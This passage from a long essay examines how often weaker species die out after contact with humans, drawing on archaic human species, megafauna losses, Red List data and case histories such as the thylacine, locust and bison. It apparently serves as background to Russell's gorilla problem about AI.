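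Fotiadou and colleagues also found an earlier contraction. Twenty of the 22 late Neanderthals with available sequences belong to one maternal line, which began to branch about 65,000 years ago. Archaeological sites from around that time cluster in south-western France, and later ones spread out again across Europe. Most late Neanderthals seem to have descended from a group that survived a cold period in south-western France. If so, Neanderthals recovered from one severe contraction when there were no modern humans in Europe, but not from the next, which came after modern humans had arrived. This suggests that modern humans had some effect, but does not prove it, because the climate also differed.

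Climate may not even explain the first contraction. Fotiadou and colleagues estimate that the area of land suitable for Neanderthals reached a low about 65,000 years ago, but *Climate change in Europe between 90 and 50 kyr BP* found no overall loss of suitable land.

### Denisovans and the island species

Neanderthals were not the only other humans alive in the last 120,000 years. The evidence for the rest is much thinner.

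| Species | Where its remains come from | Latest dates | Did it meet *Homo sapiens*? | Proposed causes of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denisovans | Siberia, the Tibetan Plateau and eastern Asia | A rib between 48,000 and 32,000 years old | Yes | Absorption, competition or climate; no direct evidence |
| *Homo floresiensis* | Flores, Indonesia | Bones about 60,000 years old, tools about 50,000 | Possibly | Drought, loss of prey, volcanic eruptions or the arrival of *Homo sapiens* |
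| *Homo luzonensis* | Luzon, Philippines | At least 50,000 years ago | Unknown | Unknown |
| *Homo erectus* | Java, Indonesia | 117,000 to 108,000 years ago | Very unlikely on Java | The spread of rainforest over open woodland |

Geneticists identified the Denisovans in 2010 from DNA in a finger bone found in a Siberian cave. Researchers have since identified a few more fossils, including a nearly complete skull from Harbin in north-eastern China. Denisovans met modern humans, because people in New Guinea and Australia inherit a few per cent of their DNA from them. Differences between the inherited pieces indicate that the two groups interbred more than once. No known Denisovan fossil shows signs of violence by modern humans, but so few bones survive that this is almost no evidence against such violence.

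*Homo floresiensis*, from the island of Flores, stood about a metre tall and had a brain about a third the size of ours. Its discoverers first thought that it had survived until 18,000 years ago or later, and so had overlapped with modern humans for tens of thousands of years. Later work on the layers of the cave where the bones were found showed that they were at least 60,000 years old. Modern humans used the same cave by about 46,000 years ago, some 4,000 years after the last tools that researchers attribute to *Homo floresiensis*. By then, rainfall on Flores had dropped steeply, and the small elephants that *Homo floresiensis* ate had become scarce. Geneticists who studied people now living near the cave found no DNA that seemed to come from *Homo floresiensis*.

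New dates also removed the evidence that modern humans met *Homo erectus* on Java. In the 1990s, researchers estimated that the last *Homo erectus* fossils there were between 53,000 and 27,000 years old, so the species seemed to have survived until modern humans arrived. A later team dated the bone bed to more than 100,000 years ago. Modern humans probably reached the island tens of thousands of years after that.

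*Homo luzonensis* is known from a handful of teeth and small bones found in one cave. Their dates are minimum ages, so the species may have disappeared long before modern humans reached the Philippines. It may also have survived for thousands of years after the last known bone.

### One pattern or several events

The disappearance of all other human species seems to support the idea that modern humans eliminated them. Neanderthals, Denisovans and *Homo floresiensis* all disappear from the record between about 60,000 and 30,000 years ago, when modern humans were spreading across Eurasia and into Australia. Before that, several kinds of human had shared the world for hundreds of thousands of years. The arrival of modern humans probably had something to do with so many losses at around the same time.

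But DNA proves contact with modern humans for only two of the five species considered here, Neanderthals and Denisovans, and modern humans had children with both. *Homo floresiensis* may be a third case. *Homo erectus* on Java probably never met modern humans, so it probably doesn't belong in the reference class. Counting every extinct human species as a victim of modern humans therefore includes cases with no evidence of contact.

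Gaps in the fossil record can also hide a period when two species overlapped. The last fossil found of a species is almost never from its last individual, and the first modern human bone found on an island is rarely from the first arrival. Modern humans and *Homo floresiensis* could therefore have overlapped for a long time on Flores, despite the 4,000-year gap in the record.

The arrival of modern humans probably contributed to the end of the Neanderthals and may have contributed to the end of one or more other human species. The causes may have differed. Drought may have weakened *Homo floresiensis* before modern humans arrived, while modern humans were already in Europe when the Neanderthals lost their last territory. Two or three cases with uncertain causes are too few to estimate how often a more capable human species eliminates another, especially when it is unclear how much more capable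 modern humans were.

### Absorption as partial survival

Neanderthals and Denisovans are extinct as separate populations, but they have living descendants. Different people carry different pieces of Neanderthal DNA, which together cover perhaps 40% of the Neanderthal genome. If seven billion people each carry 1.5%, they have the equivalent of about 100 million complete Neanderthal genomes, though there were probably never more than some tens of thousands of Neanderthals alive at once. Some of the inherited DNA is useful, such as the Denisovan gene variant that helps many Tibetans live at high altitude.

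Long before the final contact, Neanderthals had themselves absorbed an early group related to modern humans and remained Neanderthals. Fotiadou and colleagues recount evidence that the two groups interbred and that the Neanderthals' mitochondrial DNA and Y chromosomes came from that mixture.

The later mixing preserved only some Neanderthal lines. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues compared the Neanderthal DNA in living people with genomes from Goyet and Vindija Cave in Croatia. It was slightly closer to the Croatian genome, although the difference was significant only when they pooled everyone's DNA. Most of the interbreeding therefore probably happened outside north-western Europe. The Neanderthals of Belgium and northern France may have left few or no descendants, in which case absorption does not explain what happened to them.

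Even where absorption happened, it preserved Neanderthal genes more than the Neanderthal way of life. A Neanderthal's child raised among modern humans presumably learned their language and made their tools. After a few generations, no group lived or controlled territory as Neanderthals. Their descendants survived, but the Neanderthals as a people had lost all power, in Russell's sense, to control their future.

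## Extinctions caused by people: how many, and by what means

Modern humans met only a handful of other human species, too few to show how often such meetings end in extinction. But they have encountered many thousands of other animal and plant species, and biologists can count how many of those died out and how many survived.

### The loss of the largest mammals

The heaviest land animals fared worst. *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* (Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues, 2024) reviews the losses of roughly the last 50,000 years. Of 57 species of plant-eating land mammals that weighed a tonne or more, only 11 survived, a loss of 81%. The extinct species included mammoths, giant ground sloths and a giant marsupial. Very few mammal species under 10 kilograms disappeared from the continents in the same period.

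For mammals heavier than about 44 kilograms, the table gives the approximate share of genera (groups of closely related species) that each continent lost. Palaeontologists made the counts in the 2000s, and the dates come from Svenning and colleagues.

| Continent | Large-mammal genera lost | Main period of loss | Earlier human species present? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 18% | Spread over a longer time than elsewhere | Yes |
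| Eurasia | 36% | 60,000 to 5,000 years ago, varying by region | Yes |
| North America | 72% | From 20,000–15,000 to 7,000–5,000 years ago | No |
| South America | 83% | From 20,000–15,000 to 7,000–5,000 years ago | No |
| Australia | 88% | 60,000 to 40,000 years ago | No |

The continents where *Homo sapiens* was the first human species lost the most. All 11 surviving giants, including elephants, rhinoceroses and the hippopotamus, live in Africa or southern Asia. Animals there had lived beside some kind of human for more than a million years and may have adapted as the hunters slowly became more dangerous. Nobody knows how they might have done so.

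### People or climate

Researchers have argued for more than two centuries about what caused these extinctions. The last ice age brought abrupt warmings and droughts that certainly moved and shrank animal populations, and models show that the area with a climate suited to woolly mammoths shrank steeply. But those models estimate which climates mammoths could tolerate from where they lived, and hunters may already have driven them out of milder places.

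Svenning and colleagues' main objection to climate as the cause of the extinctions is that earlier ice ages were just as severe but did not kill off large mammals in particular. Elephants and their relatives lived in Europe for 18 million years and in North America for 16 million, through repeated coolings, until about 10,000 years ago.

Certain fungi grow on dung, so a lasting drop in their spores in lake mud marks the time when large herbivores became scarce. In Australia the drop came about 41,000 years ago, when the climate was not changing much. In parts of North America it came before the Younger Dryas, a sharp cold spell that began about 12,900 years ago. At sites in south-eastern Brazil and the Peruvian Andes, however, it coincided with a change in climate. Mastodon tusks show that these relatives of the elephant matured at younger and younger ages in the thousand years before they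 died out, which starving animals do not do.

Worldwide comparisons also favour a human cause. Sandom, Faurby and colleagues (2014), in *Global late Quaternary megafauna extinctions linked to humans, not climate change*, compared losses country by country and found that their severity closely followed the history of human settlement. Bergman, Pedersen and colleagues (2023), in *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna*, used the genomes of 139 living species of large mammal to estimate their past numbers. More than 90% had declined severely, starting between 76,000 and 32,000 years ago, and the spread of *Homo sapiens* explained this better than climate did. Jens-Christian Svenning co-wrote both studies and the review, so the three are not independent, but the review cites other teams with similar results.

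It is less certain how people caused these extinctions. Archaeologists have found places where hunters killed now-extinct animals in Africa, Eurasia and the Americas, but none in Australia or New Guinea, where the losses were worst. Fire, dogs and disease may have contributed. Svenning and colleagues doubt that any of these was the main cause, because none would have singled out the largest animals.

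### How light hunting can end a species

Hunters and their prey often overlapped for a very long time. South American kill sites, for example, span about 10,000 years. Hunting could still have caused the extinctions, because a species that breeds slowly can disappear under hunting so light that nobody notices the decline.

In a hypothetical herd of 10,000 large animals, females bear 600 calves a year and 400 animals die naturally, which leaves a surplus of 200, or 2%. If 100 bands of people in the region each kill two animals a year, they take the whole surplus and the herd stays the same size. If the bands average two and a half kills each, the herd shrinks by 50 animals, or 0.5%, in the first year.

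Suppose the bands kill a steady 2.5% of the herd each year, because they come across fewer animals as the herd shrinks. Over one hunter's working life of 30 years, the herd shrinks by 14% (0.995³⁰ is 0.86), which a few dry years could easily explain. It halves in about 138 years and is down to 50 animals after about 1,060. If the bands instead search harder and keep killing 250 animals a year, the herd is gone in 81 years, and the later hunters would almost certainly notice the decline.

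A herd of deer with a surplus of 2,500 a year could withstand ten times as much hunting as a herd with a surplus of 250. Larger animals generally breed more slowly, so computer models of hunting predict that the largest species will disappear first. Hunters who live mainly on small game can also keep killing the occasional large animal until none are left.

The natural surplus stays at 2% throughout the example. A herd that had filled its land would start with no surplus, so it would shrink faster in the early years.

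### The moa

The moa of New Zealand were nine species of flightless birds, the largest weighing more than 200 kilograms. Polynesians settled the islands in the late thirteenth century, and Svenning and colleagues date the loss of New Zealand's large animals to about 600 years ago. Radiocarbon dates suggest that moa survived for only one or two centuries after people arrived, and ancient DNA shows no sign that they were declining before then.

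Growth marks in moa bones show that some of the birds took up to ten years to mature. People ate the adults and the eggs, and burned large areas of forest. By one estimate, only two or three thousand people lived in New Zealand when the last moa died, or about one for every hundred square kilometres.

The moa disappeared much faster than the imaginary herd whose hunters noticed no decline, so people may well have seen the birds becoming scarce. Later Māori sayings used the moa as an image of permanent loss. Nothing suggests that the hunters wanted the birds gone, and they lost a major source of meat when the moa died out.

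### Recorded extinctions since 1500

The IUCN's Red List counts extinctions since 1500. *A Portrait of Extinction*, a redlist analysis that draws on the IUCN's database, puts the confirmed total at 951 species.

| Group | Extinct species | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Snails and slugs | 267 | 28% |
| Birds | 164 | 17% |
| Flowering plants | 138 | 15% |
| Fishes | 96 | 10% |
| Mammals | 96 | 10% |
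| Insects | 58 | 6% |
| Amphibians | 37 | 4% |
| Mussels and clams | 31 | 3% |
| Reptiles | 31 | 3% |
| All others | 33 | 3% |

A species can join the IUCN's list of extinct species long after it died out. Fräßdorf (2026) reports in *2026: IUCN lists 15 more animal species as extinct* that most of the animals added in July 2026 had disappeared decades earlier. The brush-tailed bettong, a small Australian marsupial, was last recorded in the 1920s.

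Islands make up 6.7% of the Earth's land but account for about 70% of recorded extinctions, according to *Global patterns and drivers of extinction risk in island endemic terrestrial vertebrates*. In 2025, the biologists Kristen Saban and John Wiens analysed 912 extinctions. Nearly two-thirds of those species lived only on islands, and almost a quarter of the island losses were in Hawaii, according to Mongabay's *A slowdown, not salvation* (2025). On the continents, three-quarters of the extinctions happened in rivers and lakes.

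Saban and Wiens also concluded that extinction rates peaked about a century ago and have since fallen in several groups, including plants, insects and their relatives, and land vertebrates. A companion study, *Recent extinctions of plant and animal genera are rare, localized, and decelerated* (Wiens and Saban, 2025), found that 102 of the 22,760 genera with at least one assessed species had died out, or 0.45%. It was a response to the biologists Gerardo Ceballos and Paul Ehrlich, who had said that the loss of genera was rapidly accelerating and threatened human civilisation.

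The slowdown may partly reflect where people look for extinctions, and it is a poor guide to future ones. In Stolte (2025), *Extinction rates have slowed across many plant and animal groups, study shows*, Wiens himself says that past extinctions "do not reflect current and future threats", because invasive species on islands caused most past losses, while most species threatened today live on the mainland and are losing their habitat.

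A species can also lose almost all its members without entering these totals. *Circling the drain* estimates that vertebrates weighed about 300 million tonnes 11,000 years ago, nearly all of it wild animals. By 2015 the total was 1,850 million tonnes, but livestock made up 76%, people 23% and wild animals only 1%. The estimate leaves out birds, amphibians and seals. On these figures, the total weight of wild vertebrates has fallen by more than nine-tenths, while the Red List records fewer than 1% of assessed species as extinct.

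### What caused them

The earlier count, in which introduced species had a part in 338 of 981 extinctions, comes from *The Link Between Invasive Alien Species and Extinction* (Peh and Bird, 2026) and includes species that survive only in captivity. Introduced species were the sole cause of 9% of these extinctions. They were one of several causes in another 13%, probably in 10% more and possibly in 3%. All other causes combined, including habitat loss, hunting and pollution, accounted for the remaining 66%.

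Saban and Wiens found that introduced species were the most frequent cause of extinction on islands and habitat loss the most frequent on continents, while hunting and other direct exploitation had a smaller part. Over time, losses to habitat destruction have increased, and losses to overharvesting and introduced species have declined. All such findings are uncertain because, by one estimate that Peh and Bird cite, biologists know the cause of only about a quarter of extinctions.

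These causes also differ in what people were trying to do.

| What people did | What they wanted | How the extinction related to their aim | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killed animals for use | Food, fur or oil | Side effect, usually against the hunters' own interest | Moa |
| Converted land or water | Farms, ports, water supplies | Side effect, sometimes foreseen | Parreys' thermal snail |
| Carried a species by accident | Nothing to do with wildlife | Unforeseen side effect | Guam flycatcher |
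| Released a species on purpose | Pest control, livestock or sport | Side effect, seldom foreseen | Polynesian tree snails |
| Killed animals as pests | Fewer of them, or none, in one area | Local loss intended, extinction seldom the stated aim | Guadalupe caracara |

Parreys' thermal snail lived only in Lake Pețea in Romania, which was fed by warm springs. People gained nothing from the snail's death, but they pumped out so much groundwater that the lake almost dried up in 2014. Biologists had warned of the danger and taken some of the snails into captivity, but they failed to breed them, and the last one died in June 2016.

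The Polynesian tree snails died out because of an attempt at pest control. Officials released the rosy wolfsnail, a predator, on several Pacific islands to kill the giant African land snail, which people had also introduced. The wolfsnail also ate the native tree snails, which the officials had not meant to kill. Peh and Bird report that it eliminated 51 species of a single family in less than ten years. *Extinction accounts* describes this as the most rapid extinction of any such family of island snails.

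### The share that was deliberate

The Red List has a separate code, "persecution/control", for killing a species because people regard it as a pest or a danger. Peh and Bird report only the broader heading of "biological resource use", which also covers hunting for food and logging. Documented cases still allow a rough estimate.

Farmers, herders or governments killed at least six of the extinct species as pests. Two were mammals, the thylacine of Tasmania and the Falkland Islands wolf. Four were birds: the Carolina parakeet, the Seychelles parakeet, the Lord Howe parakeet, and the Guadalupe caracara, a bird of prey from a Mexican island. These six are 0.6% of the 951 recorded extinctions, or 2.3% of the 260 extinct birds and mammals.

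Six is a minimum, because settlers did not always record what they killed or why. Fräßdorf, for example, lists persecution as one factor in the loss of small marsupials in parts of Australia. If there were four unrecorded cases for every documented one, the total would be 30, or about 3% of all recorded extinctions. That ratio is a guess, and most of the six species also declined for other reasons, such as habitat loss or hunting for fur.

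Even in these cases, people may not have wanted to wipe out the species. A farmer who shoots parakeets wants them out of his orchard and may not care whether they live elsewhere. On a small island, shooting them can still wipe out the species, because it has nowhere else to live. Malice would explain even fewer cases. Excluding all 30 leaves more than 900 extinctions, and nothing suggests malice toward the snails and fish among them.

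Testing whether hostility makes extinction more likely would also require counting the species that people persecuted but failed to eliminate, such as rats and coyotes.

### How often the weaker species dies out

The answer depends on which reference class one chooses.

| Reference class | Extinct | Total | Share extinct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All known species, since 1500 | 951 | About 2 million | 0.05% |
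| Species the Red List has assessed, since 1500 | 951 | 175,909 | 0.5% |
| Mammals, since 1500 | 96 | About 6,200 | 1.5% |
| Mammals, last 126,000 years | At least 351 | About 6,050 | 5.8% |
| Plant-eating land mammals of a tonne or more, mostly in the last 50,000 years | 46 | 57 | 81% |
| Great apes other than humans, since 1500 | 0 | 7 | 0% |
| Other human species, last 120,000 years | 5 | 5 | 100% |

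*The past and future human impact on mammalian diversity* counts at least 351 mammal species that went extinct over the past 126,000 years, compared with about 5,700 living today.

The shares range from almost none to all, partly because they cover different periods. In that study, 80 of the 351 mammal extinctions happened after 1500, about one every six or seven years. The other 271 happened over some 125,000 years, or one every 460 years. The real difference between these rates is smaller, because written records include small mammals whose bones palaeontologists may never find.

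The classes also differ in how much contact the species had with people. Most of the two million known species are insects and other small creatures, and many of them have little contact with humans. Including them lowers the share without showing what happens when two populations want the same land. The five human species raise a similar problem, because only two of them are known to have met *Homo sapiens*.

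Russell's gorilla problem brings great apes to mind. No great ape species has died out recently, but all seven living species are endangered or critically endangered. A longer period would include some extinctions. Svenning and colleagues report that mainland southern Asia lost several kinds of orangutan in the last 129,000 years. If it lost three, the share of great apes lost would be three in ten.

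### Extinctions that nobody recorded

Most invertebrate extinctions go unnoticed, but snails leave shells that biologists can identify. *Extinction accounts* reports that studies of shell collections find at least twice as many probable mollusc extinctions as the Red List does. Doubling the list's 298 mollusc extinctions would bring the total for all groups to 1,249, which is still only 0.06% of known species.

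Other biologists have extrapolated from land snails to all animals and plants, and estimate that 7.5% to 13% of known species, or 150,000 to 260,000, may have died out since 1500. But many land snail species live only on one island or even in one valley, so they are probably more vulnerable than most other species. The true share is almost certainly higher than 0.05%, but nobody knows how much higher.

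The count also depends on the standard of proof. The Red List includes 37 amphibians as confirmed extinctions, while the Royal Society's *Past and future decline and extinction of species* counts 171 that are known or presumed extinct. Biologists also sometimes declare a species extinct too early. Fräßdorf reports that a Californian fly on the extinct list was found again in 2023.

### Extinctions still to come

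Some species now counted as survivors are part of the extinction debt described earlier. The Royal Society notes that most critically endangered species are still declining. The Red List classes 49,505 species as threatened. If all of them died out, the share of assessed species lost would rise from 0.5% to about 29%.

That is far too pessimistic as a forecast, because many threatened species will survive and some are recovering. The numbat, a small Australian marsupial, fell to about 300 animals in the late 1970s because of introduced cats and foxes. People controlled the predators and bred numbats in captivity, and there are now 2,000 to 3,000. The numbat has escaped extinction so far, but it is still displaced from all but about 0.04% of its original range.

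### Choosing the class after seeing the result

Someone who already knows how each group of species fared can get almost any answer by choosing which group to count. Extinction looks like a remote danger in a count of all known species, and close to certain in a count of the largest mammals or of other human species. A fair comparison requires choosing the group before counting, for a stated reason such as slow breeding or overlap in land and food. Which of these features matters for AI is a separate question.

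The smallest classes also provide weak statistical evidence. If each human species that met *Homo sapiens* had only a 22% chance of dying out, both confirmed cases would still end in extinction about 5% of the time (0.22² ≈ 0.05). If each of the seven great ape species had a 35% chance of dying out, all seven would still survive about 5% of the time (0.65⁷ ≈ 0.05). Both calculations treat each species as an independent case, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because one cause, such as the loss of the same forest, can threaten several species at once.

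## Case histories: whether the motive changed the outcome

Most recorded extinctions happened without anyone wanting to eliminate the species. This does not show whether wanting to eliminate a species makes its extinction more likely, or whether concern for a species can prevent its extinction. Individual histories give some idea, because people have persecuted some animals, exploited others, and protected or bred still others.

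Hostility here means wanting a species gone. Farmers and doctors mostly wanted this to protect sheep, crops or people, so they had intent but not malice. Some farmers surely also came to hate the animals, but the records seldom separate hatred from these practical motives.

### Hostility that succeeded

The Falkland Islands wolf looked like a large fox and was so tame that a man could hold out meat in one hand and stab the animal with the other. It had already disappeared from much of the islands when Charles Darwin visited in 1833 and 1834, and he predicted that it would soon "be classed with the dodo". Sheep farmers poisoned it because they believed it killed lambs, and traders wanted its fur. By 1876 it was extinct.

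The wolf may not have been a separate species. According to the Zoological Society of London's *Falkland Islands were final stronghold of domesticated fox species* (2025), it was probably the last population of a South American fox that hunter-gatherers once kept as a pet. If so, the settlers killed the last of a species that had vanished from the mainland some 250 years earlier, and the wolf was tame because its ancestors had lived with people.

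Tasmanian sheep farmers blamed their losses on the thylacine, a striped, doglike marsupial. From 1888 to 1909, the government paid hunters a pound for each dead adult, and it paid bounties on more than 2,000 animals in all. Hunters made roughly a hundred claims a year until 1905, after which claims fell sharply, to two in 1909. The last known thylacine died in a Hobart zoo on 7 September 1936, 59 days after Tasmania gave the species full legal protection.

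The bounty was only one of several causes of the thylacine's extinction. Thylacines had disappeared from mainland Australia about 3,000 years earlier, probably because of people and dingoes, as *Letting the ‘cat’ out of the bag* recounts. Those in Tasmania had little genetic diversity, according to *Limited Genetic Diversity Preceded Extinction of the Tasmanian Tiger*. Captive thylacines also suffered outbreaks of a disease resembling distemper, but *Infectious Disease, Endangerment, and Extinction* calls the evidence for disease in the wild anecdotal. A simulation described in *Metamodels for Transdisciplinary Analysis of Wildlife Population Dynamics* reproduced the population crash without any disease, by combining hunting with the loss of habitat and prey, including competition between sheep and wallabies for grass. Farmers who only wanted more sheep and trappers who wanted wallaby skins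 therefore probably contributed to the extinction, along with the bounty hunters.

The most complete successes were against two viruses. The World Health Organization began an intensified campaign against smallpox in 1967. Its teams searched for patients and vaccinated the people around each one so that the virus could not spread. The last natural case was in Somalia in 1977. Veterinarians used vaccination and long surveillance against rinderpest, a cattle disease. It was last detected in Kenya in 2001, and international agencies declared it eradicated in 2011.

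Both viruses had weaknesses that a campaign could exploit. Smallpox infected only humans and caused a visible rash, and a good vaccine existed for each disease. The campaigners wanted to end the diseases. Two laboratories still hold samples of the smallpox virus.

### Hostility that failed

In the early twentieth century, government hunters in the United States trapped, shot and poisoned both wolves and coyotes to protect livestock. They eliminated wolves from nearly all of the country outside Alaska, but coyotes spread from the west and centre of the continent to almost all of it, partly because the wolves that used to kill them were gone. Federal agents still kill tens of thousands of coyotes a year.

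The hunters pursued both animals for much the same reason and with much the same methods, so biology probably explains most of the difference in outcome. Coyotes can live on mice, fruit and rubbish, and they often raise larger litters when their numbers fall. By one estimate, a coyote population can withstand losing 70% of its members every year, though the survivors would have to more than triple in number before the next year's killing.

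Rats have survived centuries of people trying to kill them with poison and traps. People can eliminate them from an island, as they did on South Georgia by dropping poisoned bait from helicopters, but on a continent new rats arrive from the next street or field. Bounties can backfire. Officials in colonial Hanoi offered money for rat tails in 1902, and some people cut off the tails and let the rats go, or bred more.

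### The Rocky Mountain locust

The Rocky Mountain locust was a grasshopper that was scarce in some years and formed enormous migrating swarms in others. In the summer of 1875, one swarm took five days to pass over Plattsmouth, Nebraska. An observer timed the insects, telegraphed nearby towns and estimated that the swarm was 1,800 miles long and at least 110 miles wide. The entomologist Jeffrey Lockwood, writing in High Country News (2003), estimated that it contained 10 billion locusts, but the figure in Serlin's interview with him (2007) is 3.5 trillion. The larger figure is more plausible, because 10 billion locusts spread over that area would be one per 50 square metres, far too few to darken the sky.

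Settlers fought back with fire, flooding and dynamite. Minnesota's effort is especially well documented because much of it became law. In 1876, the Minnesota Legislature asked Congress for a "liberal bounty" on grasshoppers and their eggs. The next year it set up its own, as Trenerry (1958) recounts in *The Minnesota Legislator and the Grasshopper, 1873-77*. The state set aside $100,000 and offered fifty cents for a gallon of eggs. It offered a dollar for a bushel of locusts in spring, but only twenty cents after the start of July. Every man aged 21 to 60 in the affected counties had to catch locusts one day a week from the end of May until July, or pay a dollar for each day he missed. Those who refused risked a fine or ten days in jail.

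Even if the state had spent the whole sum on locusts at the lowest price, it would have bought only 500,000 bushels. At a guess of 20,000 locusts to the bushel, that makes 10 billion, or about 0.3% of a swarm of 3.5 trillion.

The locusts flew away in July and August 1877. An April snowstorm had damaged many eggs and encouraged farmers to try harder, according to MNopedia, a Minnesota history encyclopedia. The Star Tribune's *Grasshoppers swarmed in 1870s, leaving Minnesota farmers destitute* concludes that none of the state's measures did much good. The farmers may have saved some crops, but they did not eliminate the locust, and another swarm reached Minnesota in 1887.

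Yet the Rocky Mountain locust soon disappeared. Collectors took the last known living specimen in Canada in 1902. Lockwood argues that between outbreaks the locust survived only in certain river valleys of Wyoming and Montana, which settlers also found best for farming. The settlers diverted streams to irrigate their crops, grazed cattle and sheep along the banks, and removed the beavers. So a small number of farmers with horse-drawn ploughs could destroy an insect whose swarms had reached from Canada to Mexico. Lockwood compares the locust to the monarch butterfly, which spreads across North America in summer but spends the winter in a few patches of Mexican forest.

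He and his students found 130 largely intact locusts in a Wyoming glacier, probably from a swarm that the wind carried there in the early 1600s. Layers in the ice showed that outbreaks had come and gone for centuries before settlers arrived. The species had therefore recovered from many earlier collapses, which suggests that the last one was different. Loss of genetic diversity was probably not the reason. *A DNA investigation into the mysterious disappearance of the Rocky Mountain grasshopper* (2004) found considerable variation in specimens from museums and the ice.

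Lockwood's explanation has some difficulties. In the 1990s, his team searched valleys near Yellowstone that nobody had ploughed or grazed, and found no locusts either. If farming alone destroyed the species, those valleys should have been a refuge. Perhaps they were too small or too isolated to sustain it. In *The fate of the Rocky Mountain locust, Melanoplus spretus Walsh*, Lockwood later considered other possible causes, including changes in forests, but still described the loss of the valleys as the accepted explanation.

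Climate is the main rival explanation. *An analysis of the contrasting fates of locust swarms on the plains* compares North America with East Asia, where swarms returned to many parts of China in the 1960s despite heavy pesticide use in the previous decade. The study attributes the difference to how often each region had the combinations of temperature and rainfall that favour outbreaks. Climate could explain why swarms stopped in North America, but it is a weaker explanation for the locust's extinction.

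Some entomologists also suspected that the locust was only the swarming form of a grasshopper that still exists. If so, the species survived and only stopped swarming. The DNA study found evidence against a close relationship with the most likely living candidate, but could not rule one out.

The evidence that the settlers' campaigns against the locust failed is stronger than the evidence that farming caused its extinction. If Lockwood is right, the settlers attacked the locust where it was most numerous and accidentally destroyed it by farming the valleys where it was scarce. They could have wiped it out on purpose if they had known it was vulnerable there.

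### Animals killed for use

Hunters who sell their catch usually stop when the animals become too scarce to pay for the trip. Suppose a week's hunting costs $40, each animal sells for $20, and a crew catches 1% of the remaining animals each week. With 200 left, the crew catches two and breaks even. Below 200, hunting loses money, so the crew stays home, and the species recovers if the survivors can still breed faster than they die.

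Sealers hunted the Antarctic fur seal almost to extinction in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. *The genetic legacy of extreme exploitation in a polar vertebrate* shows, from the DNA of more than 2,000 seals, that at least four populations survived. Each had shrunk to an effective size of about 150 to 200, but the species later grew to more than a million.

Shipwrecked Russian explorers found Steller's sea cow, a huge, seaweed-eating relative of the manatee, around the Commander Islands, east of Kamchatka, in 1741. Fur hunters on their way to hunt sea otters then stopped there to kill sea cows for meat. The furs paid for the voyage, so a sea cow was worth killing however few remained. In 1755 an engineer asked the authorities to restrict the hunt, without success, and sailors reported killing the last sea cow in 1768.

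*Steller's sea cow genome suggests this species began going extinct* argues that the sea cow's decline began before people reached the Bering Sea region. *Steller's sea cow uncertain history illustrates importance of ecological context* objects that deep channels had always cut the Commander Islands animals off from other sea cows. Isolation could explain their low genetic diversity, which would then be weak evidence about the rest of the species. Hunters almost certainly killed off this last known population. A claim that sea cows also survived until recent centuries near St Lawrence Island, Alaska, relies on bones bought from traders. *The dilemma of trade samples and the importance of museum vouchers* (Pyenson, Parham and Velez-Juarbe, 2016) questions whether such bones are good evidence.

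Scarcity can also raise the price of an animal. Hunters killed great auks, large flightless seabirds of the North Atlantic, for meat, oil and feathers. As the birds became rare, collectors paid for skins and eggs, and in 1844, on an Icelandic island, fishermen killed the last known breeding pair to sell to a dealer. *Demographic reconstruction from ancient DNA supports rapid extinction of the great auk* found little sign that the species was in danger before intensive hunting began.

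The passenger pigeon died out because its survivors could not recover. North America had roughly four billion passenger pigeons in the nineteenth century, and the last known one died in the Cincinnati Zoo in 1914. Loggers felled the forests where the pigeons fed, while professional hunters used the telegraph and railways to follow the flocks. *Novel evolutionary dynamics of small populations in breast cancer*, which uses the bird as an analogy for cancer treatment, explains that the pigeons relied on large flocks to escape predators and to find food and breeding sites. Small flocks therefore kept shrinking, and would have done so even if nobody had hunted them.

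In 1857, a committee of the Ohio legislature decided that the passenger pigeon needed no protection. Michigan banned the killing of passenger pigeons forty years later, when hardly any were left.

### Concern: how late it came and what it cost

Concern for the American bison also came late. Hunters killed bison for their hides, and some army officers welcomed the slaughter because it deprived the peoples of the Plains of food. Hostility toward people therefore sped up the loss of an animal that hardly anyone hated. Congress passed a bill to restrict the killing in 1874, but President Ulysses Grant let it lapse. In 1889, the naturalist William Hornaday counted only 1,091 bison, including captives, down from at least 30 million. Much of the recovery began with a few ranchers who caught calves and bred them. There are now about 20,000 plains bison in conservation herds and some 400,000 on commercial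 ranches.

Whalers reduced the blue whales of the Antarctic from about 239,000 to perhaps 360 by the early 1970s. Hunting them was not banned until the mid-1960s, and Soviet fleets secretly broke the ban. The population has grown since, but still numbers only in the thousands. The humpbacks that breed off Brazil fell from about 27,000 to some 450 in the 1950s, then recovered to about 25,000. Protection ended the whalers' trade, but they were already running out of whales to hunt. *Ancient DNA indicates a century of overhunting did not reduce genetic diversity* notes that most overhunted marine mammals recovered quickly once hunting was regulated and no longer paid. The recoveries were therefore due to falling profits as well as concern for the animals.

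Mountain gorillas needed more than a ban on hunting to recover. A 1981 census found 254 in the Virunga Mountains of central Africa, one of their two remaining habitats. Between 1967 and 2008, Virunga groups that were used to people, and had daily guards and veterinary care, grew by about 4.1% a year. Groups without this care shrank by about 0.7% a year, even though they also lived in national parks. At these rates, a population with this care would double in about 17 years, while one without it would halve in about a century. The groups may have differed in other ways, such as how close they lived to poachers, but the gap is large. Counts published in 2018 and 2019 found a total of 1,063 gorillas across both habitats.

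Protecting the gorillas has been dangerous and expensive. Armed groups and poachers have killed more than 200 rangers in Virunga National Park in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Tourists help pay for the gorillas' care, and a permit to spend an hour with them in Rwanda costs $1,500, so local governments have a financial reason to protect the gorillas in addition to any concern for them.

A species can die out even when people try to protect it. Polish kings reserved the last aurochs, the wild ancestor of cattle, for themselves and paid villagers to look after them in the forest of Jaktorów. Inspectors counted 38 animals in 1564, four in 1602 and a single cow in 1620, which died in 1627. Domestic cattle grazed in the same forest and may have brought disease.

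### Usefulness, welfare and control

While the aurochs disappeared, the cattle descended from it multiplied to about 1.5 billion. People cleared land for cattle, fed them through winter and killed the wolves that hunted them. The aurochs got none of this help and lost its grazing land to cattle.

That kind of protection can end when people find a substitute. Farms in the United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915, but only about 3 million by 1960, after tractors and cars had taken over their work. Nobody campaigned against horses, but owners sold many for slaughter and bred fewer replacements. Riding and sport have since replaced some of the lost demand. They account for most of the six to seven million horses now in the country, a count that includes horses kept off farms.

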